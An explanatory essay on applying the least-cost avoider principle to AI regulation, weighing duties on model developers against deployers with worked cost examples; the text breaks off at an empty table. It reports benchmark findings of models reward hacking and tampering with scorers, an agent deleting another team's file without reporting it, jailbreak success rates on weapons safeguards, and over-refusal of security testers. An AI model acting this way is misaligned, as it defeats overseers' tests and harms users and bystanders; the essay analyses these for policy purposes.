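# The least-cost avoider principle in AI governance, and whether acting on model developers is enough

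## What is the least-cost avoider principle, and who is in the AI value chain?

The least-cost avoider principle holds that responsibility for preventing a harm should go to whoever can prevent it, or reduce its risk, at the lowest cost. Lawyers also call this party the cheapest cost avoider. The principle comes from the economic study of tort law, under which injured people claim compensation, and writers on AI policy use it to decide who should answer for AI's risks. A common interpretation assigns this responsibility to the few companies that train general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products, because one correction to such a model reaches every product that uses it.

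### Harm plus precaution

Suppose a software fault will cause a loss of 100 unless someone acts. The supplier can remove the fault for 20, and the customer can work around it for 35. If both act, the total cost is 55, and the second precaution prevents no further loss. The supplier is the least-cost avoider because it can prevent the loss at the lowest cost. The 100 can also be an expected loss, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000.

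The comparison adds the money spent on precaution to the harm itself. Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, made that sum the thing to minimise in his book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), and he counted the expense of running courts and insurance as well. The judge and legal scholar Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, disputed much of the book but called the search for the cheapest cost avoider a justifiably influential simplification. A law that sought only the fewest accidents would demand precautions that cost more than the harm they avert. Say that the supplier's 20 cuts the expected loss from 100 to 8, and that removing the last 8 would take another 15. The total is 28 after the first step and 35 after the second, so the supplier should stop, and a residual risk of 8 remains. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on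 liability rules, put this in general form. If c(x) is the cost of a level of care x, and d(x) is the damage to expect at that level, the aim is to minimise

c(x) + d(x),

and the minimum lies where c′(x) = −d′(x): the last unit spent on care saves exactly one unit of harm.

The American judge Learned Hand set out the Hand formula for negligence in a 1947 case. Under this formula, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden (B) was smaller than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < PL. If neither party acts in the software example, both are negligent, because their burdens of 20 and 35 are both below the expected loss of 100. The formula alone therefore does not settle which of them should have acted.

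The least-cost avoider principle places the duty to prevent a harm on the party that can do so at the lowest cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that a court can build the principle into any negligence rule by requiring no care from the party with the higher cost. Their cases include two barges on a collision course, either of which could change speed, and two bystanders on opposite banks of a river in which someone is drowning. In both, one party's effort makes the other's useless. Economists call such precautions substitutes, and the principle in its strict form applies only to them.

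### Why the law's choice matters

Even if the law mistakenly burdens the customer, the difference of 15 need not be wasted. The customer would rather pay the supplier 25 to remove the fault than spend 35, and the supplier would accept because the work costs it only 20. The cheaper party therefore does the work either way, and the law affects only who pays for it.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes this argument with the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. Herds of one, two, three and four steers destroy 1, 3, 6 and 10 tons of crops a year, and each ton is worth $1. If the cattle-raiser is liable, adding a third steer costs him $3 a year in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 a year to keep two steers instead of three, and he loses that payment if he keeps the third. The third steer costs him $3 either way,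 so the herd is the same size under both rules. The farmer will never pay more than $9 a year to be rid of the cattle, because a fence costs that much, just as the software customer will never pay more than 35.

Coase also used the cattle example to show that preventing this kind of harm to one party harms the other. Protecting the crops means having less meat. The cost of a precaution therefore includes any good it prevents. For example, a safeguard that makes a model refuse questions about dangerous chemistry also keeps some chemistry students from getting answers.

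All this assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase thought very unrealistic. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that it is kept. In the software example, a bargain saves 15. If making it costs 16, nobody will, and the parties are left with whatever the law first decided, even if that was the wrong choice. For much of the harm that people do with AI, bargaining would cost far more than it saves. A woman whose face appears in a fabricated video, for example, had no chance to negotiate beforehand with the company whose model produced it.

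Coase saw two other ways of getting the right party to act. One is for a single firm to own both activities, so that a manager's decision replaces the bargain. The other is direct regulation, which he thought most promising where a nuisance such as factory smoke affects many people. He added that officials are fallible and open to political pressure, that general rules will apply to cases they do not fit, and that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest.

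### Cheapest to act, or best placed to decide

So far, "least-cost avoider" has meant the party that can take the precaution at the lowest cost. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, shifted the emphasis to judgement. They argued that the loss should fall on the party best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result.

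The two versions can pick different parties. Suppose ten customers use the faulty software. The fault would cause three of them a loss of 100 each and the other seven a loss of 5 each. The supplier can repair each installation for 20 but cannot tell the two groups apart, so it can either repair all ten for 200 or repair none and leave a total loss of 335. Each customer knows how much it could lose. If the customers handle the fault themselves, the three facing large losses spend 35 each on repairs and the other seven accept a loss of 5 each, for a total cost of 140. The customers pay more per repair than the supplier would, but the total is lower because they repair only the installations where the loss would be large. If the customers could cheaply tell the supplier which group they belong to, the supplier would make only those three repairs and the total would fall to 95.

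The Hirschoff and Calabresi version also requires less of the court. It belongs with strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Because that party bears the whole of c(x) + d(x), it has an incentive to find the minimum itself. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that the court then needs to know only the size of the damage, whereas under a negligence rule it must also work out how much care would have been right. The court must still choose the liable party, which can be difficult because the party best suited to make the calculation may not be the one best suited to act on it, a distinction Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa credit to a 1992 article by Gilles. In AI, these are often different companies.

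### The seven roles

The AI value chain is the sequence of parties from chipmakers to the people who use a finished product. "Upstream" means closer to the making of the model, and "downstream" means closer to its use. *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), divides the chain into seven roles. The last column of the table below applies these roles to a hypothetical AI assistant that listens to a doctor's consultation and drafts the medical note.

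| Role | Examples | Part in the clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC | Make the processors that train and run the model |
| Cloud providers | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Rent out those processors |
| Data suppliers | Scale AI, Mercor, Amazon Mechanical Turk | Supply text and human-labelled examples for training |
| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI | Train the general-purpose model |
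| Application companies | Cursor, Character.AI, HireVue | Turn the model into a product that writes medical notes |
| Enabling platforms | Amazon's marketplace, TaskRabbit, Meta's social networks | Carry the result into the world, as a prescription network does |
| End users | Businesses, public agencies, individuals | The clinic that buys the assistant and the doctor who signs the note |

Imagine that a patient says she stopped taking a blood thinner last month, and the draft note lists it as a current medicine. The model developer could have trained the model to handle such remarks more reliably. The company behind the assistant could have linked each line of the note to the matching moment in the recording, so that a doubtful entry would take seconds to check. The doctor could have read the note before signing it, and the prescription network could have flagged a new drug that interacts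 badly with the blood thinner. The chip maker could only have refused to sell the chips. Curl and Rozenshtein describe measures at the chip level as the bluntest, since a limit on chips holds back medical research as much as weapons work.

The patient may suffer the harm, but she has none of the seven roles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds her to the chain as the "recipient", someone who experiences what the system does but had no part in producing it. Coase's bargaining is hardest for recipients.

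A single company can fill several roles. Google designs chips, rents out cloud computing, holds a vast supply of data through YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind and offers its own application, Gemini. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that rules should attach to the role rather than the corporation. It also follows from Coase's point about firms that when one company both trains the model and sells the application, a manager can decide which team should fix a fault. Two companies that share the work need a contract instead, and each needs to know something about the other's costs.

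Lawyers and legislators use the same role names for different parties. A *model developer*, which EU law calls the provider of the model, trains a general-purpose model. A *downstream developer* modifies someone else's model or builds a product on it, as the maker of the note-taking assistant does. A *deployer*, in the EU's usage, is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, here the clinic. But Curl and Rozenshtein call the company that builds the product the "application deployer" and count the clinic among the end users. Reed and colleagues likewise use "deployer" only for the companies in the middle that adapt a model to a particular purpose.

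Three technical terms matter as much because each affects who can act. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. The assistant's maker might fine-tune a general model on thousands of medical notes. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and change, because its trained parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) are public. If the assistant is built on such a model, its maker can alter the model without the original developer ever finding out. An *AI agent* is a model that is connected to tools and given a goal, so that it takes actions as well as answering questions. Reed and colleagues distinguish between choosing the goal, which the human user does, and choosing the means, which the agent does. An assistant that only drafts a note for a doctor to read is not an agent in this sense. If it also orders the repeat prescription,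 it is an agent, and the doctor may read the note too late to stop the order.

Knowledge is also spread along the chain. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations but not how others will use the models, while users know their own purposes but may not know those limitations. Because nobody has all the relevant knowledge, the Hirschoff and Calabresi test is hard to apply. This also complicates the simpler test, since the cost of a precaution depends on where it is needed.

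Curl and Rozenshtein are sympathetic to the principle, but they do not assign every risk to the model developer, and they accept that people can dispute who the least-cost avoider is. When a system produces plausible but false medical information, for example, they find that the developer, the company behind the application, the platform that spread the falsehood and the reader who relied on it could each have prevented the harm at some cost. They also cite the health-law scholars Price and Cohen, who wrote in 2024 that neither the developer nor the hospital is quite the cheapest cost avoider when medical AI goes wrong. As a starting point, Curl and Rozenshtein would assign responsibility for unpredictable failures, such as invented facts, to developers and application companies, and responsibility for deliberate misuse to the end user. For material that is harmful in any context, such as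 sexual images of children, they suggest joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole damage from any responsible party, which then claims shares from the others.

### From paying afterwards to preventing beforehand

The least-cost avoider principle is about who pays for an accident, but it is now also used to decide who must test an AI model before release. Posner recalls that before Coase and Calabresi, the only economic question people asked about accidents was how best to compensate the victims. Coase and Calabresi pointed out that the prospect of having to pay changes how people behave, including victims. If the purpose of liability is to make someone take care in advance, a lawsuit is only one way to do it. Legislators can also require the precaution and fine those who omit it.

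A rule backed by a fine may even work better than liability. Two parties who cannot see each other's costs do not know which of them a court will blame. Suppose the software supplier could prevent a loss of 100 with a repair costing 20, and the customer could prevent it for 35. If the supplier sees only a 15 percent chance that the court will name it, it expects to pay 15 and does nothing. If the customer puts its own chance at 30 percent, it expects to pay 30 and also does nothing, so the loss occurs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa add that care by either party spares both from liability. Each therefore pays the full cost of its own precaution but shares the benefit, and both do too little. They call this the tragedy of common safety. A fine avoids it by penalizing the failure to take precautions, whether or not an accident follows. However, they assume an ideal regulator and leave out the possibility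 that the industry captures it.

Curl and Rozenshtein give more practical reasons for acting early. Some harms are irreversible, some happen too fast for any remedy, and many victims cannot afford to sue. But they also note that harms are hard to predict when a technology has so many applications, and that rules written in advance are likely to be too broad.

The principle is also harder for regulators to apply than for courts. A court looks back at one accident and a few known parties, while a regulator has to compare costs across thousands of uses, most of which have not gone wrong yet, and can easily end up guessing. Calabresi claimed that the change from fault-based lawsuits to workers' compensation, under which injured employees recover without proving fault, had made an enormous difference to the number of workplace accidents. Posner objected that Calabresi offered no data, that it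 is unclear whether the change had any systematic effect, and that it may even have increased injuries by making workers less careful. Anyone who claims that model developers can prevent some harm at the lowest cost needs the same kind of evidence, including evidence of how everyone else will behave once developers carry the duty.

### What "enough" means

To be the least-cost avoider is one thing, and to be the only party who needs to act is another. Let x stand for what model developers spend on preventing a given risk, y for what everyone else spends, and D(x, y) for the harm that remains to be expected. The total cost is

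x + y + D(x, y),

to which a lawmaker should add the expense of enforcement. Acting on model developers is enough for that risk when the total is lowest at y = 0. In the earlier figures, a precaution costing 20 cut an expected loss of 100 to 8. Let the party who took it be a model developer, and suppose that a clinic could cut the 8 to 1 by spending 3. The total would drop from 28 to 24. The developer would still have been the right party to act first, and acting on the developer alone would not have been enough.

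The answer can differ by risk because D differs. An invented fact in a medical note, a hiring tool that turns away qualified women, a fraudster's fake voice and a terrorist's request for help with a pathogen lead to harm by different routes, involving different parties. The answer also depends on the alternative. Almost any sensible duty on developers looks better than doing nothing. The harder comparisons are with rules on particular uses, such as hiring or medicine, with spending the same money on protecting the targets of misuse, and with dividing duties along the whole chain. The question is therefore for which risks the sum of harm and precaution is lowest when model developers act alone, and for which it would be lower under one of those alternatives or some mixture.

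## Why are model developers so often the cheapest place to act?

The case for acting on model developers starts with the savings from fixing a fault once in the model instead of separately in each product built on it. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model takes on the model's faults along with its abilities. If the model tends to recite private details from its training data, a clinic's note-taker, a bank's help desk and a school's tutor built on it may do the same. The company behind each product could add a filter to catch the details, or the developer could train the tendency out of the model, which would benefit all of them.

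### One fix, many products

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make this argument in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of how the EU's AI Act applies to agents. They hold that changing the model is a more reliable way to stop agents from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content than requiring every agent builder to add overlapping safeguards. They base this on the structure of the industry and do not measure the costs, so it helps to work out when it would be true.

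Let F be the developer's one-off cost, B the value of the lawful uses that its safeguard blocks, and R<sub>U</sub> the expected harm that the safeguard removes. The alternative is for n deployers (here, all the companies using the model in their products or their work) to spend c each and together remove R<sub>D</sub>. Acting upstream is cheaper per unit of harm removed when

(F + B) / R<sub>U</sub> < nc / R<sub>D</sub>.

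In a hypothetical example, a thousand companies use a model, and without precautions criminals would use their products to write malicious software that does $12 million of damage. For $2 million, the developer can train the model to refuse such requests. This prevents $9 million of the damage, but the model also refuses some security testers, whose lost work is worth $1 million. Alternatively, each company can spend $5,000 on monitoring its own users. The companies know their customers, so together they prevent $10 million of the damage, at a total cost of $5 million. Acting through the developer is cheaper, because it costs $3 million in total, or about $0.33 per dollar of damage prevented, compared with $0.50 for the companies.

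Now suppose the developer's training is cruder, and the model refuses security work worth 4 million. The developer spends the same and stops as many criminals as before, but acting on the developer now costs 6/9, or about 0.67, so the companies are the cheaper place to act. This is true whenever the blocked work is worth more than 2.5 million.

Near that point the ratio can be misleading, because it measures value for money and leaves out how much harm remains. If the blocked work is worth 2.2 million, the developer still has the better ratio, at 0.47. But precautions, blocked uses and remaining damage add up to 7.2 million if the developer acts and 7 million if the companies do. A lawmaker who has to choose between the two should choose the one with the lower total.

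More customers help the developer's case, though only up to a point. Write b for the value of blocked uses per company, and r<sub>U</sub> and r<sub>D</sub> for the harm removed per company by each route. Dividing through by n turns the condition into

F/n + b < c × (r<sub>U</sub> / r<sub>D</sub>).

In the example, the right-hand side is 5,000 × 0.9, or 4,500. When b is 1,000, acting at the developer is cheaper once at least 572 companies use the model, and when b is 4,000, it is cheaper only with more than 4,000 companies. When b is 4,500 or higher, no number of companies is enough. More customers lower the developer's engineering cost per customer, but not the cost of wrongly refused requests, because every product that gets the fix also gets the mistaken refusals.

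The downstream cost could also fall if a security firm built one monitoring tool and sold it to all thousand companies, which would then pay much less than 5,000 each. The developer's advantage from scale is therefore larger where each deployer would have to build its own tool than where they can all buy the same one.

### Harms that are the same everywhere

Blocking an output loses the least value when the output is harmful whoever asks for it. Curl and Rozenshtein's example was sexual images of children, and the two examples from Gardhouse and colleagues are similar. No clinic, bank or school needs a model that recites a stranger's medical history. A deployer's knowledge of its customers adds little here, so r<sub>U</sub> is close to r<sub>D</sub>, b is close to zero, and the developer only needs to spread F over enough products to be the least-cost avoider.

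Malicious software is a harder case, since a criminal and a security tester may type the same request. Whether a rejected job application or a recommended dose is harmful depends on who receives it and why, so the developer may lose its advantage in those cases.

### What only the developer can reach

Some precautions are available to nobody else. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, compiled 27 measures that developers could take. Among them are removing high-risk material from the training data, training the model to avoid unsafe behaviour, hardening it against hostile prompts, and "unlearning", which means deleting a particular capability, such as pathogen design, from a finished model. A company that rents access to a model over the internet normally has no way to do these things. It can write instructions for the model,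 restrict the tools an agent may use, and screen what goes in and comes out. (With an open-weight model it can do more, for better and worse.)

The developer also guards the model's weights. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains the weights without permission can bypass downstream safeguards and run the model in unsafe ways. A hospital may carefully monitor its own assistant, but that monitoring doesn't cover a stolen copy of the model on someone else's servers.

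Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested the cheapest precaution a deployer can take, which is to tell the model to behave. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, first with no warning against cheating, then with an instruction to solve the task legitimately, and then with a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure. These few sentences of text cut the cheating rate from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and four models cheated more when given a warning. A deployer that wants to eliminate the remaining cheating has to do something more expensive or rely on the developer to do it.

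Other evidence suggests that the deployer is better placed to act. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks that contained tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the work. Simple hardening of the models' environment cut the rate of these exploits by 87.7 percent, or 5.7 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The models completed as many tasks as before. Whoever sets up the environment can harden it without changing the model, and in a real product this is usually the company that builds or runs the product.

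The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also suggests that training has limits. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman interprets this to mean that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a developer's fix could work in its own tests but weaken on a customer's hardest tasks, where a hardened workspace would be most useful.

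### Expertise and money

A precaution costs less for a party that already knows how to take it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, model developers generally have more technical expertise and more resources than downstream companies, while downstream companies better understand where and how the models are used. They also note that American software suppliers have sometimes left their users to manage risk, which can fail when users do not control what they are responsible for.

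Even finding out whether a model is safe takes skill. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and that good evaluations are hard to build. Models can also defeat the tests by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have an ability it lacks. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If a government institute that specialises in testing has this trouble, a thousand clinics and law firms working separately are unlikely to do better, and each would pay to learn the same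 lessons.

The developer also has what Gardhouse and colleagues call "far greater leverage" over misuse. It decides when to release a new capability, who may have it, and what security measures come with it. Sometimes it is also the only party in the chain that wants to act. They cite a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers, most likely sponsored by the Chinese state, reportedly used agents based on Anthropic's Claude. Requiring deployers to take care would have prevented nothing, because the deployers were the attackers. That left the developer and the organisations under attack as the remaining candidates for preventing the harm.

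However, the same article describes deployers as perhaps the best able to control agents once they are in service, because deployers choose an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings. It raises the concern that the AI Act requires comparatively little of deployers, and concludes that risk management for agents cannot end with the model developer.

### A short list of firms to watch

The total cost includes enforcement, which is more expensive when there are more firms to supervise. A regulator with 60 technical specialists could assign ten to each of six developers, but if it supervised 6,000 deployers, each specialist would be responsible for a hundred. Even if it inspected deployers at random, it would need many more staff to have a comparable chance of noticing a failure. Gardhouse and colleagues report that governments already struggle to pay for the deep technical expertise needed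 to supervise AI agents, which strengthens the case for using that expertise where it covers the most products.

Having only a few developers to regulate also has drawbacks. Six companies can organise more easily than 6,000, and they know far more about their models than officials do. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the AI Act could weaken the constraints on agents by relying on industry standards and codes of practice, giving companies wide discretion, and letting them play a large role in writing the standards. And if the regulator gets a rule for six developers wrong, the error affects every product built on their models at once. If it regulated deployers instead, it might see the rule fail in one industry before imposing it on another.

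### How much developers' choices matter

All these arguments assume that a developer's actions make a real difference to the companies below it. The best recent evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly. Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

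Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

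| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. A company that builds an agent on one of these models starts from that model's rate before it writes any instructions or safeguards. Faisal quotes Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, as saying, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default." Rates also vary among models from the same company. Google's range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, so neither the technology nor the company fixes the rate.

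The models vary in size, ability and training all at once, so Gray Swan's comparison does not show how much of the difference between them comes from safety work. The results also don't include what a lower rate cost the developer, how much damage each kind of cheating would do, or how much of it a deployer could have prevented with a hardened workspace. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models could easily change. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes the scenarios harder for outsiders to check. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to developers.

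The ranking also depends on the hazard. In tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, according to Faisal. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in 94.3 percent of cases when the attackers had 15 attempts. A buyer who chose a model for its low cheating rate might not get the one that best resists attack.

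A deployer's choice of model is itself a precaution, and the tracker makes it easier to take. Once cheating rates are public, a deployer can avoid most of the cheating by picking a different model, though that model may cost more or perform worse. Developers then have a commercial reason to lower their models' cheating rates, even without a new duty to do so. This works for harms the deployer would suffer, such as a deleted file, but less well when the harm falls on someone else, because the deployer then has less reason to accept a more expensive or worse model.

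### Evidence on safeguards in the model

Before such measurements existed, policymakers relied largely on expert opinion. In 2024 Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would work against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The share of experts who agreed that a given measure would be effective varied with the risk.

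Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the highest agreement, at 70 to 91 percent. Agreement was 70 to 86 percent for assessing risks before release, 62 to 87 percent for independent audits before release, and 51 to 84 percent for filtering inputs and outputs. At least 91 percent of the experts considered each measure technically feasible.

The survey is good evidence that informed people thought developers could do a great deal, but much weaker evidence that developers could act most cheaply. It covered only measures that developers would take, so respondents did not compare an audit of a model with, say, a hospital's checks on its own use of one. They assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would supervise them. Only six respondents (7.9 percent) worked in industry, where people know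 most about the costs. The most popular measure also depends partly on customers, because many incidents happen in a customer's product and the developer may learn of them only if the customer reports them.

Two years later, we have measurements of how well some of these safeguards hold. Gray Swan tests whether attackers can get models to help with chemical or biological weapons by wording requests to evade the safeguards. It reports that a single attempt has a 1.4 percent chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for chemical requests and a 2.9 percent chance for biological requests, compared with 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, break rates per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

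The best safeguards stop nearly every attempt, and every product that uses the model with those safeguards in place benefits. But a determined attacker will try more than once. If attempts were independent and each had a 2.9 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 of them would have about a 44 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a method that fails or succeeds once may keep doing so, and a developer that notices the pattern can close the account. Still, Faisal reports that Gray Swan found that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Even a small remaining chance of a harm as large as a biological attack can justify further spending, some of which may do more good outside the model.

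### Further up the chain: chips and cloud

If acting on a few developers is cheaper than acting on thousands of deployers, acting on even fewer chip makers might look cheaper still. Very few companies design and manufacture advanced AI processors, and their products are physical objects that officials can count and trace. Controls on computing power also apply before a model exists, which matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release.

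The main attraction of chip controls, though, is that they do not need the developer's cooperation. Everything described so far depends on the developer being willing to fix its model, or at least being within reach of a court or regulator. American officials have little power to make a laboratory in Beijing train its model differently, but they can forbid American companies to sell it processors.

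The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories responded by renting time on such chips in data centres in other countries. The export controls had moved the activity to the next point in the supply chain, and American policymakers have since tried to control this remote access as well.

Controls like these may slow a laboratory down, but how much the delay reduces harm depends on what others do with the extra time, for example whether hospitals and power companies repair their software before more capable attackers arrive.

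In the formula, chip controls can have a modest F and an enormous B, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein called them the bluntest measures. A developer can at least try to train a model that refuses a criminal and helps a security tester. An official deciding whether to license a shipment of processors may know the buyer, the quantity and the data centre, but has to guess which models the processors will train and how people will use those models.

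## When should the cheapest party do the whole job?

The cheapest party should do the whole job when its precaution makes other parties' precautions largely unnecessary, but not when its precaution works only if others act too. If a developer has trained a model not to recite private details, a clinic's privacy filter has little left to catch, and the clinic can save its money. If the developer has trained the model to flag doubtful entries in a medical note, the flags achieve nothing until someone at the clinic reads them, so the clinic needs to act even if the developer is the cheaper party.

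### Substitutes and complements

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa write the total cost of a risk as

l(x, y) + x + y,

where x and y are what two parties spend on care and l is the expected loss that remains (the D of the earlier formula). Precautions are substitutes if more care by one party makes the other's care less useful, and complements if it makes the other's care more useful. In calculus, the test is the sign of ∂²l/∂x∂y. Care reduces l, so a positive sign means that y reduces it by less when x is already high, and the precautions are substitutes. A negative sign means that they are complements, and zero means that neither affects the value of the other.

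Suppose an AI product has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The developer and the deployer can each take one measure that costs 20.

| Who acts | Substitutes: chance of harm | Substitutes: total cost | Complements: chance of harm | Complements: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| Developer alone | 1% | 30 | 6% | 80 |
| Deployer alone | 1.5% | 35 | 7% | 90 |
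| Both | 0.9% | 49 | 1% | 50 |

With the substitutes, only the developer should act. The deployer's measure costs 20 and would save 85 if nobody else acted, but it saves only 1 once the developer has acted. Having both act gives the lowest risk but is worse overall than having either act alone.

In the example with complementary measures, the deployer's measure saves 30 by itself and 50 after the developer has acted, so both should act. The developer is still the cheaper party, at 80 compared with 90 for the deployer. A lawmaker who looked only for the cheaper party would correctly pick the developer, but the total cost would be 30 higher than necessary.

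The strict principle applies only when the parties' precautions are perfect substitutes. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also mention a looser version, in which the next unit of care should come from whoever gets the most safety for the money. That version is always right, but they point out that it is just another name for preventing accidents efficiently. It gives no reason to stop after one party. Anyone who cites the principle to justify acting on developers alone therefore needs the strict version, and has to show that the precautions are close to perfect substitutes.

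The same condition limits a common warning about gaps in liability. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them without liability encourages it to underinvest in precautions. This is a problem when the parties' precautions are complements. When they are perfect substitutes, the party with higher costs should spend nothing, so leaving it without liability is fine.

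Whether one party is enough also depends on the size of the harm. In the substitutes example, the second measure lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth 1 when the harm is 1,000 and 20, the measure's cost, when the harm is 20,000. Above 20,000, both parties should act. The threshold is lower if the measures overlap less. Suppose the developer's measure misses 10 percent of accidents, the deployer's misses 15 percent, and the misses are independent. Together they leave a 0.15 percent chance of an accident, and it is worth paying for both whenever the harm exceeds about 2,350. For a harm as large as an epidemic, even heavily overlapping safeguards can each be worth their cost.

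In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian uses city walls to describe three ways people's efforts can combine. A wall's strength may depend on everyone's total effort. There may be several walls, of which only the highest matters. Or there may be one wall that is only as good as its lowest point. If protection depends on total effort or the highest wall, the party with the lowest cost should do all the work. If it depends on the lowest point, everyone has to build to the same height, and each additional builder is another possible weak point. Citing the legal economist Steven Shavell, Varian concludes that the least-cost avoider doctrine is correct only in rather special circumstances.

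Protecting a model's weights is probably a weakest-link problem when the developer and a cloud provider both store copies, since a thief will choose the easier target. Making one company pay for every theft would not work well, because the other would be fully compensated and have no reason to take care. Varian finds that this kind of problem calls for a negligence rule, which holds each party to a standard of care.

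### Who acts when nobody has to

Even when one party should do all the work, the wrong one may end up doing it. In Varian's total-effort case, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does everything and the others free-ride. Suppose a developer can add a unit of reliability for 1 and a hospital can add it for 2. A failure would cost the developer 10 in lost business and the hospital 50. The hospital has 25 at stake for each unit of cost and the developer has 10, so the hospital does the work at twice the developer's cost. It also does too little, because it ignores the developer's loss. Varian's remedy is to charge the party with the lower cost for the others' losses, so the developer would pay 50 for a failure.

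Deployers can also free-ride on one another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how one company's effort to verify AI output helps others by producing precedents, tools and shared knowledge about safety. The company pays the full cost of verification but gets a small part of the benefit. In the paper's model, if the company also bears none of the social cost of failures, its effort falls to zero. This free riding can occur even where deployers are the right parties to act, and adding more deployers does not solve it.

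### The tragedy of common safety

Liability can produce a similar result between two parties who would both be willing to take care. In the earlier example, a supplier and a customer each gambled that a court would blame the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model can be used to calculate the cost of such gambles.

Suppose a developer and a deployer can each prevent a harm of 1,000 alone. Each party's prevention cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, and each knows only its own. If the harm occurs, a court learns both costs and makes the party with the lower cost pay.

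A developer whose cost is 450 and that does nothing will have to pay the 1,000 only if the deployer also does nothing and turns out to have a higher cost. The chances of these are about 62 and 55 percent, so the developer expects to pay about 340, which is less than 450, and does not act. It is right to allow for the chance that the deployer will act, since its own care would then be wasted. But it also ignores the cases in which the deployer would have to pay, because it gains nothing by preventing the harm, even though the harm is just as large. In equilibrium, each party acts only if its cost is below 382, although the total cost would be lower if each acted whenever its cost was below 500.

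A fine of 500 for failing to take care, whether or not an accident follows, solves this problem. The developer takes the precaution because it costs 450, which is less than the certain fine. The deployer's actions no longer affect how much the developer has to pay. The official enforcing the fine needs to check only whether the developer took the precaution, whereas the court had to find out what the precaution would have cost each party.

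The timing matters too, because a developer usually trains its model before a deployer decides what to add. The model gives these results for parties who choose without seeing each other's actions, and for a deployer who can see whether the developer has acted:

| Situation and rule | Developer acts if its cost is below | Deployer acts if its cost is below | Chance of harm | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
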